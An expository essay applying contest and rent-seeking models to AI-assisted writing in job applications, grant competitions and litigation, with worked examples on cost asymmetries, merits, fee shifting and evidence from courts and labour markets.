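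Suppose an able applicant needs one hour to write a page of a job application, a less able one needs two, and each would spend up to ten hours to be thought able. The less able applicant will write up to five pages to pass as able. If the able applicant writes just over five, which takes about five hours, the employer can tell them apart. Now suppose AI reduces the time per page to 10 and 20 minutes. The less able applicant will now write up to 30 pages, so the able one has to write just over 30, which again takes about five hours. This is another form of the constant-spending result.

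But AI may help the weaker writer more. If a page now takes the able applicant 10 minutes and the less able one 12, the less able applicant will write up to 50 pages, so the able one needs more than eight hours to stand out. If the two times become equal, no number of pages will separate them. (The numbers are an original illustration.) *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) reaches this conclusion in a fuller model that includes the prices AI companies charge. Applicants can end up worse off than without AI, even if employers still learn exactly who is able, because the burden of the extra writing can exceed what AI saves.

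The best evidence on which of these happens comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications they attracted between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application consists of a price and a short letter. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score the letters from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the job, and marked down letters that workers had copied from another application. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on a job and the application.

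Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, workers who spent longer on a cover letter wrote letters that scored higher, and among those hired, higher scorers were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A letter that scored one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 cut in the worker's price.

By the spring and summer of 2024, that figure had fallen to about $15, and scores no longer predicted how well the job would go. The website had added its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Letters written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT, and workers who spent more time on them got lower scores. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell letters apart, but they had less reason to care about the differences. The same workers' scores rose sharply when the tool arrived, which suggests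 that AI was the cause.

Entry rose as well. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and the share from people who had never been hired on the site rose from 12.5 to 20.7 per cent. Employers filled about the same proportion of jobs, so each application was less than half as likely to succeed. The average time per application fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08, but multiplying by the average number of applications gives a rough total of 43 minutes of applicants' time per job before and 68 minutes after. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other reasons for the extra applications, such as a weaker market for programmers.

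Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT and used it to simulate the same market with letters that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers did worse because they tended to have higher costs and price decided more of the contests. Their public profiles also revealed little of their ability. The total loss was only about 1 per cent of the combined gains of workers and employers, because employers paid lower wages for weaker workers. The simulation is more extreme than the market in 2024, when employers still gave letters some weight.

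The results fit a loss of information better than a race to write more impressive letters, since workers spent less time on each one. But the jobs were small, and applicants might respond differently if more were at stake. Employers can also rely on other evidence. Vaccari's model includes evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial, and Vaccari cites a study by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which employers relied more on work histories as letters became less informative. Writing help does not always make hiring worse. Vaccari also cites an experiment by Wiles and colleagues (2025) in which help from software that did not generate text led to more hiring, with no sign that employers were less satisfied.

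### Grants, journals and repeated entry

Competition for a fixed number of places can intensify without AI. Card and DellaVigna, cited in Wang's *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), found that annual submissions to the five leading economics journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while the number of published articles fell and the acceptance rate dropped from about 15 to 6 per cent. Published papers also became nearly three times as long, so effort per entry rose along with the number of entries. Wang's own model predicts that if AI makes all junior researchers more productive, a strong record will be less likely to win each of them a place on a doctoral programme, because the number of places stays the same.

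When applying takes less effort, the same person can also enter many times. In a notice on fairness in grant applications, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025), which funds medical research, reported that some researchers were each submitting a great many applications, perhaps using AI to write some of them, and that this could strain its review process. Almeida (2026), in *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year*, says the notice described one researcher who submitted more than 40 applications in a single round.

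Since 25 September 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher. Resubmissions and renewals count towards the six, while training and conference grants are exempt, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*. NIH's wording does not establish how many of the extra applications AI produced. The limit stops one researcher from submitting dozens of low-effort applications, but it does not restrict how many researchers apply.

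## Who wins when costs fall unequally

So far, all contestants have paid the same price per page. In many disputes, one side pays much less because it employs its own lawyers or has argued the same point many times. If AI narrows that difference, the higher-cost side will win more often, but total spending will also rise.

### Two sides with different costs

Let firm A pay c1 per page and firm B pay c2. As before, each firm adds pages until the last one is worth only what it costs. With two firms, this condition is

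c1 · x1 = c2 · x2 = rV · p1 · p2,

where p1 and p2 are their chances of winning. The firms therefore spend the same amount of money, and the one with cheaper pages gets more of them. In general x1/x2 equals c2/c1. Substituting this into Tullock's formula gives A a probability of winning of

p1 = c2^r / (c1^r + c2^r)

and total spending of

2rV(c1c2)^r / (c1^r + c2^r)².

Suppose r is 1 and AI has cut A's cost per page to $50, while B still pays $500. A wins 91 per cent of the time. Each firm spends about $8,260, which buys 165 pages for A and fewer than 17 for B. Total spending is about $16,500, or 17 per cent of the prize. If B then gets the same tools and also pays $50, each firm wins half the time and spends $25,000. Making the contest even therefore raises total spending to 50 per cent of the prize.

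The firms spend less in the unequal contest because extra pages change the result less. When the firms are evenly matched, a 1 per cent increase in pages is worth $250 to whichever firm makes it. When A has a 91 per cent chance of winning, the same percentage increase is worth only $83 to either firm, because A is already likely to win and B is unlikely to catch up.

B is better off when costs become equal, even though it then spends three times as much. Its expected gain rises from about $800 to $25,000, while A's falls from $82,600 to $25,000. A loses $33,500 more than B gains, and the two sides spend that difference on additional pages.

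The effect is larger in an all-pay auction, where the side with more pages always wins. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, gives the average spending of two bidders who value the prize differently. Restated for firms that value it equally but have different costs, with A's the lower, total spending is

V · c1/c2.

B will never file more than 200 pages, because 200 pages at $500 each cost as much as the prize. A can match 200 pages for $10,000, so it never spends more than that. In equilibrium, B files nothing nine times out of ten, and the two firms spend an average of $10,000 in total. If B's price also falls to $50 a page, average total spending rises to $100,000. B then wins half the time instead of 5 per cent of the time, but its expected gain is still zero. A's expected gain falls from $90,000 to zero because the firms spend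 that amount on additional pages.

The table follows two firms as A adopts AI first and B catches up later.

| Price per page, A / B | A's chance in the lottery | Total spending, lottery | Total spending, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 / $500 | 50% | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| $250 / $500 | 67% | $44,400 | $50,000 |
| $50 / $500 | 91% | $16,500 | $10,000 |
| $5 / $500 | 99% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
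| $5 / $5 | 50% | $50,000 | $100,000 |

A fall in legal spending soon after AI arrives could therefore mean that one side has become much stronger rather than that disputes have become permanently cheaper.

These figures assume that each firm knows the other's costs and stake, and Kirkegaard shows that this assumption matters. When each bidder knows only its own value for the prize, making one of two equal bidders slightly keener leads both to spend more. Applied to unit costs instead of values (an original calculation), Kirkegaard's equations imply that a small cost advantage leaves total spending almost unchanged, because A spends a little less and B a little more. A very large advantage still drives B out. Inequality reduces total spending most reliably when the gap is wide and both sides know about it.

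Whether equal costs are worth the extra spending they cause depends on what the contest decides. If two firms are lobbying for the same monopoly, consumers gain nothing from a closer fight. In a lawsuit where one side is right, however, equal costs can produce more correct verdicts. Suppose, as in the courtroom model of Skaperdas and Vaidya, that B is in the right and its evidence is twice as strong, but each page it files costs ten times as much as A's. With r = 1, B wins 17 per cent of the time and the two sides spend a total of $27,800. With equal costs, B wins 67 per cent of the time and they spend $44,400.

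### Unequal stakes and unequal wealth

The two sides may also have different amounts at stake. Suppose a policyholder wants $1,000 from an insurer, and the insurer values a win at $10,000 because paying would encourage similar claims. If they pay the same price per page and r is 1, each spends in proportion to its stake, about $83 and $826. The insurer wins 91 per cent of the time, just as it would with equal stakes and a tenfold cost advantage. These odds stay the same if the price of a page falls equally for both sides. The policyholder would have an even chance only if its pages cost a tenth as much as the insurer's.

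In *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, a review of models of such contests, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) point out that unequal stakes add a second kind of loss, because the prize may go to the side that values it less. If a licence is worth $100,000 to firm A and $50,000 to firm B, and their costs are equal, the firms spend $33,300 in total, compared with $50,000 if it were worth $100,000 to both. But B wins a third of the time, and each time it does, $50,000 of value is lost. The average loss is $16,700, which cancels the saving. If B could sell the licence to A afterwards, that loss would vanish, but the prospect of a sale can make the firms fight harder for the licence.

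Wealth alone makes no difference in these formulas. A firm with $30,000 in the bank and a firm with $30 million would both choose to spend $25,000 on a dispute over $100,000, although this is most of the first firm's money. Hirshleifer (1991) similarly observed in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

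Suppose, for example, that one side has 250 hours and the other has 150. Each can use an hour to produce goods worth $1 or to fight over what both sides produce. An hour of fighting brings the same gain to either side, so with r = 1 each does best to fight for 100 hours. The richer side then produces $150 of goods and the poorer side $50, and they split the $200 equally. The poorer side spends two thirds of its time fighting, compared with 40 per cent for the richer side.

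Hirshleifer found that the richer side improves its relative position only when the contest is decisive enough. As decisiveness (r) rises, both sides want to fight for longer, and eventually the poorer one runs out of hours. The paradox of power, in which the poorer side gains on the richer one, therefore holds only while the poorer side has enough hours for the effort it wants to make, and many people in disputes with companies don't.

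### Money, hours and skill

Suppose a homeowner with only $1,000 to spend is suing a builder for $100,000. The builder's best reply is to spend $9,000. At $500 a page, the homeowner files two pages and the builder 18. At $5 a page, they file 200 and 1,800. The homeowner wins 10 per cent of the time in both cases, because the price falls equally for both sides and the builder still files nine times as many pages.

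Cheaper pages can even make the homeowner worse off, because high prices limit how much influence the builder's money can buy. In this example, each side has a starting weight of 40 pages, as in the earlier model of disputes too expensive to fight over. At $500 a page, the homeowner files two pages and the builder about ten, too few to affect the outcome much, and the homeowner wins 46 per cent of the time. At $5, the homeowner files about 200 pages and the builder about 1,900, and the homeowner's chance of winning falls to 11 per cent. (The calculations here and in the rest of this discussion of money, hours and skill are original.)

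A shortage of time is a different problem, because a company can hire more people but an individual can't add hours to the day. Suppose the homeowner has no money for a lawyer but can spare ten hours. At two hours a page, the homeowner can write five pages. The builder replies with about 27 pages at $500 each, and the homeowner wins 16 per cent of the time. If AI cuts the homeowner's time to 12 seconds a page and the builder's cost to $5 a page, the homeowner can file 3,000 pages and wins 39 per cent of the time.

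But 12 seconds is too short to read a page. If the homeowner spends six minutes checking each page, ten hours is enough for only 100. The builder, which can pay people to check, files about 1,300, and the homeowner's chance falls to 7 per cent. In this model, AI helps the homeowner only if it cuts the time a page takes by a larger proportion than it cuts the builder's cost.

The homeowner does much better if there is a limit to how much useful work either side can do. Under the earlier formula in which the hundredth page adds almost nothing, a homeowner who files five pages against the builder's 50 has a 17 per cent chance of winning. With AI, both sides file about 100 pages and the homeowner's chance rises to 50 per cent. So AI is most likely to help short-handed people in simple disputes, where a competent letter covers nearly everything worth arguing.

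Many people give up before making any effort. Hoffman's *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* cites figures from the law professor Jennifer Oliva on health insurance claims denied under US Affordable Care Act plans. In 2023, patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denials, and most of those who appealed won. Some of the others may have lacked the time or not known that they could appeal. Those who did appeal may have had unusually strong cases, so the figures don't show how many more would win with help.

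A litigant's skill determines how much each page counts. With r = 1, a litigant whose pages count half as much is in the same position as one who pays twice as much per page. AI could close this gap by supplying the arguments an expert would use. But Alan Heimlich, an insurance lawyer whom Hoffman quotes, says that AI-written filings contain "little or no reference to procedural rules", and he expects insurers to defeat more claims on procedure without reaching their substance. Hoffman adds that people also differ in how well they can judge which AI to trust.

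Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues instead represent skill by giving each side its own value of r, as does Cunningham in notes on whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. With different values of r, the constant-spending result no longer holds. Suppose r is 1 for the builder and 0.8 for the homeowner, whose later pages increasingly repeat earlier ones. The homeowner no longer has a budget limit, and each side pays $500 a page. The builder wins 72 per cent of the time, and the two sides spend $36,700 in total. If the price falls to $5 for both, the builder wins 85 per cent of the time because it makes better use of the extra pages, and total spending drops to about $22,800.

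### Whether AI narrows the gap

The case for AI as an equaliser is that companies already have lawyers and most people who quarrel with them do not, so even a mediocre tool that both sides can use will help the individual more. Hoffman describes a New York tenant whose landlord had raised the rent after complaints about broken laundry machines. The tenant used ChatGPT to write the kind of threatening letter that people used to have to pay a lawyer for. It cited the city's rent rules, and the landlord fixed the machines.

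Companies can respond with AI too. Hoffman reports that it writes nearly all of the roughly 50,000 messages that claims staff at the insurer Allstate send each day, with employees reviewing them. A well-drafted letter also used to suggest that its sender had the money to pursue the dispute. Now that anyone can produce one, Hoffman expects companies to respond to evidence of determination that is harder to produce, such as a formal complaint to a regulator. Companies also have records of past claims, which could help them identify the customers least likely to appeal, and AI drafting gives customers no equivalent information.

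In a later post, *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes* (2026), Hoffman argues that even the present parity is temporary, because AI companies are selling computing below its long-run cost to win customers. When prices rise, Hoffman expects businesses to keep their automated systems for delaying and denying claims, while consumers save their computing budget for other things. Hoffman sees a choice between two bad outcomes: "abundant compute dissipates resources, but scarce compute reifies power disparities." The unequal-cost model has the same trade-off, in which the fairer contest is more expensive.

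A price rise alone would not produce this reversal. If both sides paid ten times as much per page, the standard model would predict the same ratio of efforts and the same winner. Hoffman's conclusion holds only if companies get better prices than consumers, or if consumers drop out first because they have less at stake. The second condition is plausible. Suppose the policyholder has $1,000 at stake and the insurer has $10,000, and each again has a starting weight of 40 pages. By an original calculation, the policyholder stops writing once a page costs more than about $2, but the insurer continues until it costs $62.50. A price rise from $1 to $10 would therefore stop only the policyholder from writing.

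### Is computing being sold below cost?

Accounts that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026, before a planned stock market listing, provide a partial test of Hoffman's description. It fits the company much better in early 2025 than in mid-2026. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in early 2025 the company took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. In the quarter ending in June 2026, it took in $2.08, even counting the cost of training new models. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts that quarter's revenue at $11.6 billion and its computing costs at $5.6 billion.

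According to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million the next quarter. The main causes were $5 billion of short-term computing, bought at well above the company's usual rates, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable gifts with shares. Revenue was still $17 billion, or roughly $1.70 for each dollar of computing.

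These averages could hide a subsidy to ordinary users, because business customers might be paying enough to cover losses on consumer subscriptions. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic does not disclose its revenue or cost per token, the small unit of text it uses to bill most usage. Other AI companies may also have weaker finances. But the accounts do contradict the general claim that AI companies must be selling computing below cost.

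Hoffman also cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company could go bankrupt if it bought a trillion dollars of computing and revenue fell short. That risk is a weak reason to expect higher prices. Strauss and O'Reilly compare AI companies to airlines that must pay for their aircraft whether or not the seats are full, and airlines with empty seats usually cut fares.

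Prices have risen for some AI products and fallen for others. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests falls five- to tenfold each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that the decline may slow and that tests may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models, which tend to be less reliable in other uses.

The best models have not become cheaper in the same way. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.6 years for the middle class, but follow no clear trend for the most advanced. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports rising prices for Google's models and for OpenAI's leading one, though Anthropic's were flat or falling. These prices are for successive models, so a buyer who pays more may also be getting a better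 model.

Even a large price rise would hardly matter for a single letter. At $50 per million tokens, a 1,500-token letter would cost less than eight cents. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates that AI agents, which can search records, draft and revise by themselves, use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot, so a letter written by one could cost up to $2.25. A long dispute would need many such tasks. Gartner expects AI companies' costs to keep falling, but doubts that the companies will pass on all the savings or that cheaper tokens will give everyone access to the most capable models.

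Given this evidence, the old imbalance in letter-writing is unlikely to return, since the ability to write today's letters should keep getting cheaper. A gap between users of the best models and users of free or cheap ones is more plausible. If the price of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, someone who can pay only a tenth of the current price must wait roughly 12 to 17 months for it, and by then the company can buy something better. The delay matters little if last year's model can already make every useful argument, but it could matter a great deal if better work always helps. If each page from the company's model counted twice as much as a page from the other side's, the other side would win only one time in three, even if both paid the same price per page.

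## How litigants choose what to spend

The side with more money or cheaper lawyers is not always in the right. Whether cheap effort harms the deserving side depends on how the merits of the case enter the contest success function.

### Merits as a multiplier

Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed a contest success function for lawsuits in which the facts multiply each side's effort:

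p1 = w·x1^r / (w·x1^r + (1 − w)·x2^r).

Here w, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the facts favour the plaintiff. Suppose firm B owes firm A the $100,000 and w is two thirds. With r = 1, each of A's pages counts as much as two of B's, as in the earlier courtroom example.

One more page raises A's chance of winning by r·p1·p2/x1, the same expression as in a contest without merits, and one more page from B raises B's chance by r·p1·p2/x2. If both pay c per page, they stop at the same number of pages. Equal efforts cancel out of the formula, so A wins with probability w. Each firm spends rVw(1 − w), and the total is

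2rVw(1 − w).

The price of a page appears in neither result. With r = 1, the firms spend $44,400 between them whether a page costs $500 or $5. If w were 0.9, they would spend only $18,000, because extra pages would be unlikely to change the verdict. (The result requires r times the larger of w and 1 − w to be at most 1. Above that, the weaker side would do better to file nothing.)

Hirshleifer and Osborne judge a legal system by its total cost and by whether the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault. When costs are equal, the match is exact at any price of effort, and a higher r only makes the trial more expensive. When costs are unequal, r also affects who wins. If A's pages cost ten times as much as B's, lowering r from 1 to one half raises A's chance from the 17 per cent calculated earlier to 39 per cent, because B's lead in pages then counts for less. (This figure and the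 two examples that follow are original calculations.)

Hirshleifer and Osborne also consider trials in which one side commits to its effort before the other replies. If A commits to $50,000 of work first, B gains nothing by replying, and A wins for certain. If B commits first, it spends $12,500, A replies with $18,750, and A wins three quarters of the time. When both sides have equal costs, the side in the right does better under either order than when both choose at the same time.

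The weight w can reflect more than merit. Chen (2018), in *Essays on Civil Litigation and Contest Theory*, uses a similar term for everything that favours one side before the lawyers start work, including the judge's biases and policy preferences. In their recent work on conflict, Skaperdas and Vaidya separate the court's ability to tell true claims from false ones from the judge's prior leaning. If A's evidence is twice as strong but the judge initially gives A a one-in-three chance of being right, the two cancel and A wins half the time.

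### Merits as a head start

The facts could instead give A a fixed lead. Suppose the signed contract is worth m pages to A before either firm files anything:

p1 = (x1 + m) / (x1 + x2 + m).

Let m be 100. At $500 a page, A files nothing, B files about 41 pages, and A wins 71 per cent of the time. At $5, A files 4,900 pages, B files 5,000, and A wins only half the time. The contract is still worth 100 pages, but that hardly matters in a file of nearly 10,000. Total spending rises from $20,700 to $49,500. (These are original calculations.)

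In *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, Osório and Luppi (2019) note that a constant of this kind can represent a presumption in the defendant's favour, but they set it to zero for most of their analysis. This presumption would also matter little if effort became cheap and litigants exerted much more of it.

The multiplier seems to describe an ordinary contract trial better than a head start does. A's lawyers can use the signed contract throughout their argument, and an hour spent looking for supporting evidence is more likely to succeed for A than for B. A head start fits a court that handles cases in bulk, where one document favours one side and nobody has time to check the rest.

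However, the multiplier protects A only if w stays constant while the file grows from 100 pages to 10,000. A judge who can only skim the file may be worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. If w falls to one half as a result, A again wins only half the time.

Osório and Luppi's own formula limits what effort can achieve. They assume that part of each side's argument is unsound and that the opponent can turn that part to its own advantage. If a fraction a of A's argument is sound and a fraction b of B's, then

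p1 = (a·x1 + (1 − b)·x2) / (x1 + x2).

Suppose 90 per cent of A's argument is sound but only 60 per cent of B's. A's chance of winning then stays between 40 and 90 per cent, however much either firm spends. If their costs are equal, it is 65 per cent, whatever the price of a page. Because A's chance can't fall below 40 per cent even against a vastly richer opponent, this formula protects a poor litigant with a good case much more than the others do.

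### When the loser pays

So far, each firm has paid its own costs whatever the verdict. This is the American rule. Under the English rule, the loser also pays the winner's costs. Both rules are rare in their pure form. Chen cites a 2009 survey in which winners still had to pay 25 per cent of their actual costs in England, 30 to 45 per cent in Australia and 33 to 50 per cent in Singapore.

Let s be the share of the winner's costs that the loser must repay, and let e1 and e2 be what A and B spend. A's expected gain is then

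p1·V − e1 + s·p1·e1 − s·p2·e2.

If r = 1 and the facts are evenly balanced, p1 is e1/(e1 + e2), and the last two terms simplify to s(e1 − e2). A's expected gain becomes

V·e1/(e1 + e2) − (1 − s)e1 − s·e2.

So each extra dollar A spends costs it only 1 − s on average. A has no control over the last term, which depends on B's spending. Fee shifting therefore changes A's incentives in the same way as a cut in the price of a page. In the standard contest, each firm spends until its own cost reaches V/4. Here that happens when (1 − s)e1 equals V/4, so total spending is

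V / (2(1 − s)).

If the loser repays half, each firm spends $50,000 instead of $25,000. A cut in the price of a page would leave each firm's bill at $25,000 and buy more pages. Fee shifting keeps the price of a page the same but moves part of the bill to the loser, so the extra pages raise the total. At s = 1, an extra dollar of spending costs a firm nothing on average, and the model has no equilibrium with finite spending.

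Between equal firms, the expected repayments balance out, so each firm expects to gain V/2 less what it spends. That gain is zero when s is one half and negative when s is higher, so a firm that is free to stay out will go to trial only if s is at most one half. Once in, a firm may lose more by giving up than by continuing. If s is 0.75, each firm spends $100,000 and A expects to lose $50,000. But if A filed nothing while B spent $100,000, A would lose the case and owe B $75,000.

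For other values of r, the same steps give total spending of rV/(2 − s(1 + r)). The table applies this formula to the $100,000 dispute.

| Decisiveness (r) | Loser repays nothing | Loser repays half | Loser repays everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $12,500 | $18,200 | $33,300 |
| 0.5 | $25,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.75 | $37,500 | $66,700 | $300,000 |
| 1 | $50,000 | $100,000 | no finite equilibrium |

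Firms that can stay out will not go to trial if the total exceeds $100,000, so under full repayment they will fight only if r is at most one half. This agrees with a result in Farmer and Pecorino's *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game* (1999), which Osório and Luppi report as requiring r to be below one half. Farmer and Pecorino conclude that whether fee shifting is desirable depends heavily on r.

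England holds trials, so at least one assumption in the version with r = 1 and evenly balanced facts must be wrong. If winners recover 75 per cent of their costs, as in England, equal litigants would go to trial only if r were about 0.71 or less. Osório and Luppi offer another explanation. In their formula, a firm can never be sure of winning, and so can never be sure of recovering what it spends. If two thirds of each side's argument is sound, each firm spends $25,000 under full repayment and expects to gain $25,000. By an original calculation, each would spend about $8,300 under the American rule.

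Fee shifting puts more pressure on the side with the weaker case. With w at two thirds and r = 1, the side in the wrong would rather stay out once s exceeds about 28 per cent (an original calculation). If both sides had to fight with s at one half, the side in the right would win 73 per cent of the time instead of 67, and total spending would rise from $44,400 to $73,200.

Chen proves, for a broad family of contest formulas, that more fee shifting makes verdicts more predictable and usually raises spending. In a very one-sided case, however, a little fee shifting can lower spending. In the model with r = 1, this happens when w is above about 91 per cent.

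A cap on repayment has a much milder effect. Suppose the loser repays the winner's costs up to $10,000. Once both firms have spent more than that, spending another dollar doesn't increase the repayment. But the repayment raises the difference between winning and losing from $100,000 to $120,000, because the winner receives $10,000 and avoids paying $10,000. Each firm therefore spends $30,000, compared with $25,000 under the American rule.

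These models assume that litigants care only about money. Chen also studies litigants who want to hurt each other and finds that spite strengthens the effects of fee shifting. A judge recalled a divorce in which the husband spent millions to keep his wife from having a painting that later sold for less than half a million.

### Evidence on fee shifting

*Litigation Spending and Care under the English and American Rules* (Massenot, Maraki and Thöni, 2021) reports a laboratory test of the prediction about spending. One participant could pay for precautions to avoid harming another, and if harm occurred, the two fought a contest in court. They spent more under the English rule than under the American rule, and the prospect of a costlier trial led potential injurers to take more care. When the parties could settle first, the English rule raised spending in court even further, but it did not change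 the settlement rate or the level of care.

Coughan and Plott, in *An Experimental Analysis of the Structure of Legal Fees*, also found that litigants spent more at trial under the English rule. Fewer disputes went to trial, but average spending per dispute still rose.

The best evidence from real litigation comes from England. From 2000, claimants with "no win, no fee" agreements could pass additional costs on to defendants who lost. In *'No Win, No Fee', Cost-Shifting and the Costs of Civil Litigation*, Fenn, Grembi and Rickman compared claims against employers before and after the change and found that costs rose by about 25 per cent.

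These results also have some bearing on AI, because fee shifting lowers what an extra hour of legal work costs the litigant. In both the laboratory and the English claims, litigants used more legal work under fee shifting. But fee shifting also raised the penalty for losing, which cheaper drafting would not do.

Florida applied the English rule to medical malpractice lawsuits from 1980 to 1985. The economists Hughes and Snyder found that, under the rule, plaintiffs dropped 54 per cent of lawsuits after the first exchange of evidence, up from 44 per cent, and the proportion that reached trial halved. This is what the model predicts if fee shifting drives out weak cases. The findings do not show how spending changed in any given case, because the remaining cases were probably stronger.

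In October 2010, England's specialist court for smaller intellectual property disputes capped the costs a winner could recover from the loser at £50,000, while the High Court kept its existing rule. *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation* (Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues, 2021) uses data collected by hand from more than 2,000 case files. Patent filings in the specialist court rose by about 65 per cent relative to the High Court, although the numbers were small, with eight filings in 2010 and 25 in 2011. After the change, larger plaintiffs spent less on litigation, while smaller ones settled more often and won less often.

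The fall in spending fits the contest model but can't confirm it. In Helmers and colleagues' model, the cost of a trial is fixed, and average spending falls because more cases settle and different plaintiffs sue. Their analysis of patent outcomes in the smaller court also used only 15 cases from before the cap and 52 from after.

The rise in filings can be consistent with the finding in *Rent-Seeking and Litigation* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2015) that limited fee shifting can reduce the number of lawsuits. The paper compares limited fee shifting with the American rule, under which each side pays its own fees, while the English court replaced an uncapped rule. Limited fee shifting could produce more lawsuits than full repayment but fewer than no repayment.

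### More legal work for the same result

*AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that AI could make legal work much cheaper without making it cheaper for clients to get what they want. The paper distinguishes the outputs of legal work, such as briefs and contracts, from outcomes, such as winning a case or closing a deal. Outcomes often depend on whether one side's work is better than the other's. If AI makes both sides more productive, each needs more and better work to reach the same outcome, and the extra work uses up the saving. Law firms that bill by the hour have little reason to limit that extra work.

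This is close to the constant-spending result, with pages as the output and the chance of winning as the outcome. Curl and colleagues extend it to negotiations, where lawyers try to outdo each other over disclosures and wording. They report that merger and acquisition agreements grew from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. But longer contracts may also be better, and Curl and colleagues cite the legal scholar John Coates, who considers the added length a useful response to new legal risks.

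The argument assumes that both sides save in the same proportion. Otherwise, the side that saves more will win more often. It also assumes that useful work is almost unlimited. Curl and colleagues accept that it may not be, since some legal doctrines are only so complicated and courts often limit the length of filings. Where useful work runs out, a lower cost per page reduces total spending, and clients keep the savings.

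The argument also assumes that more work does not improve the verdict. Curl and colleagues doubt that any improvement would justify overwhelming judges, but this is a judgment about courts that can't be derived from the theory. Suppose better research on both sides helps the judge see who is right, and w rises from two thirds to 0.8. The deserving side then wins 80 per cent of the time, and total spending falls from $44,400 to $32,000. If the judge is overwhelmed instead, w falls and both results get worse.

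Curl and colleagues do not claim that the arms race is inevitable. Among other reforms, they suggest that judges appoint neutral experts paid by both parties, instead of each side hiring its own. If one neutral report settles a technical question, neither side gains much by commissioning a longer one.

### Raising the opponent's costs

A litigant can also gain by making the case more expensive for the other side. Curl and colleagues' main example is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each party must hand over relevant documents. One side can demand far more than it needs, and the other can hide the important documents among masses of irrelevant ones, a tactic that continued after documents became digital. Curl and colleagues also cite a case in which one side printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper so that its opponents would struggle to read them and feel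 sick.

Adding these costs to the contest shows how the constant-spending result can fail even when only the ratio of pages affects the verdict. (What follows is an original extension of the model.) Suppose each page A files costs B an amount d to read and answer, and the reverse. With r = 1 and evenly balanced facts, A's expected gain is

V·x1/(x1 + x2) − c·x1 − d·x2.

A can't control B's pages, so the last term does not affect how many pages A files. Each firm still files V/(4c) pages and spends $25,000 on them. But it must now also deal with the same number of pages from its opponent, and the cost of doing so grows as pages become cheaper.

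Suppose answering a page costs d = $20. If writing a page costs $500, each firm receives 50 pages and spends $1,000 answering them. If writing a page costs $5, each receives 5,000 pages and spends $100,000 answering them. Each firm would then expect to lose $75,000 by going to trial, so both would pay a lot to avoid one. In general, taking part is worthwhile only if d is no greater than c, the cost of writing a page.

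If AI also cuts the cost of answering a page to 20 cents, each firm again spends only $1,000 on its opponent's pages. The danger is therefore greatest where software can write demands but people must answer them. A company that must check thousands of documents for confidential material before handing them over may be in that position.

### Clients without an opponent or a lawyer

Some legal work is not a contest. Curl and colleagues give the example of estate planning, where there is normally no opponent writing a rival will, so the client can keep whatever AI saves. Negotiation is partly a contest, because lawyers fight over how to divide the gains but can also look for terms that benefit both sides.

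The arms-race argument is also weakest for people who had no help before. According to Curl and colleagues, more than 70 per cent of defendants in debt collection lawsuits lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit and responding is not complicated.

Suppose a collector sues for $2,000 and the facts favour the defendant two to one. A defendant who does not respond loses the full $2,000. If both sides have equal costs and respond as the model predicts with r = 1, each spends $444 and the defendant wins two thirds of the time. The defendant's average loss, including the cost of the defence, falls to about $1,100. Total spending rises, but some of it prevents a wrong result. If a simple answer to the complaint can make every useful point, the defendant's costs could be much lower.

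Curl and colleagues think that rules against practising law without a licence may keep such help from the people who need it. New York has a tick-box form for answering debt claims, but its options include "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and sued to protect them from prosecution. A federal judge granted an injunction, but an appeals court overturned it because the judge had applied the wrong legal test. It is unclear whether an AI tool that gave the same advice would break the rules.

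AI could also help by reducing work unrelated to the dispute. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 study by the legal software company Clio in which lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on work they could bill, and collected payment for 1.6. They spent much of the rest finding clients, doing administrative work and chasing payments. If AI cuts these costs and lawyers lower their fees, clients who already have lawyers may buy more hours to match their opponents. The main beneficiaries would be people who previously could not afford a lawyer.

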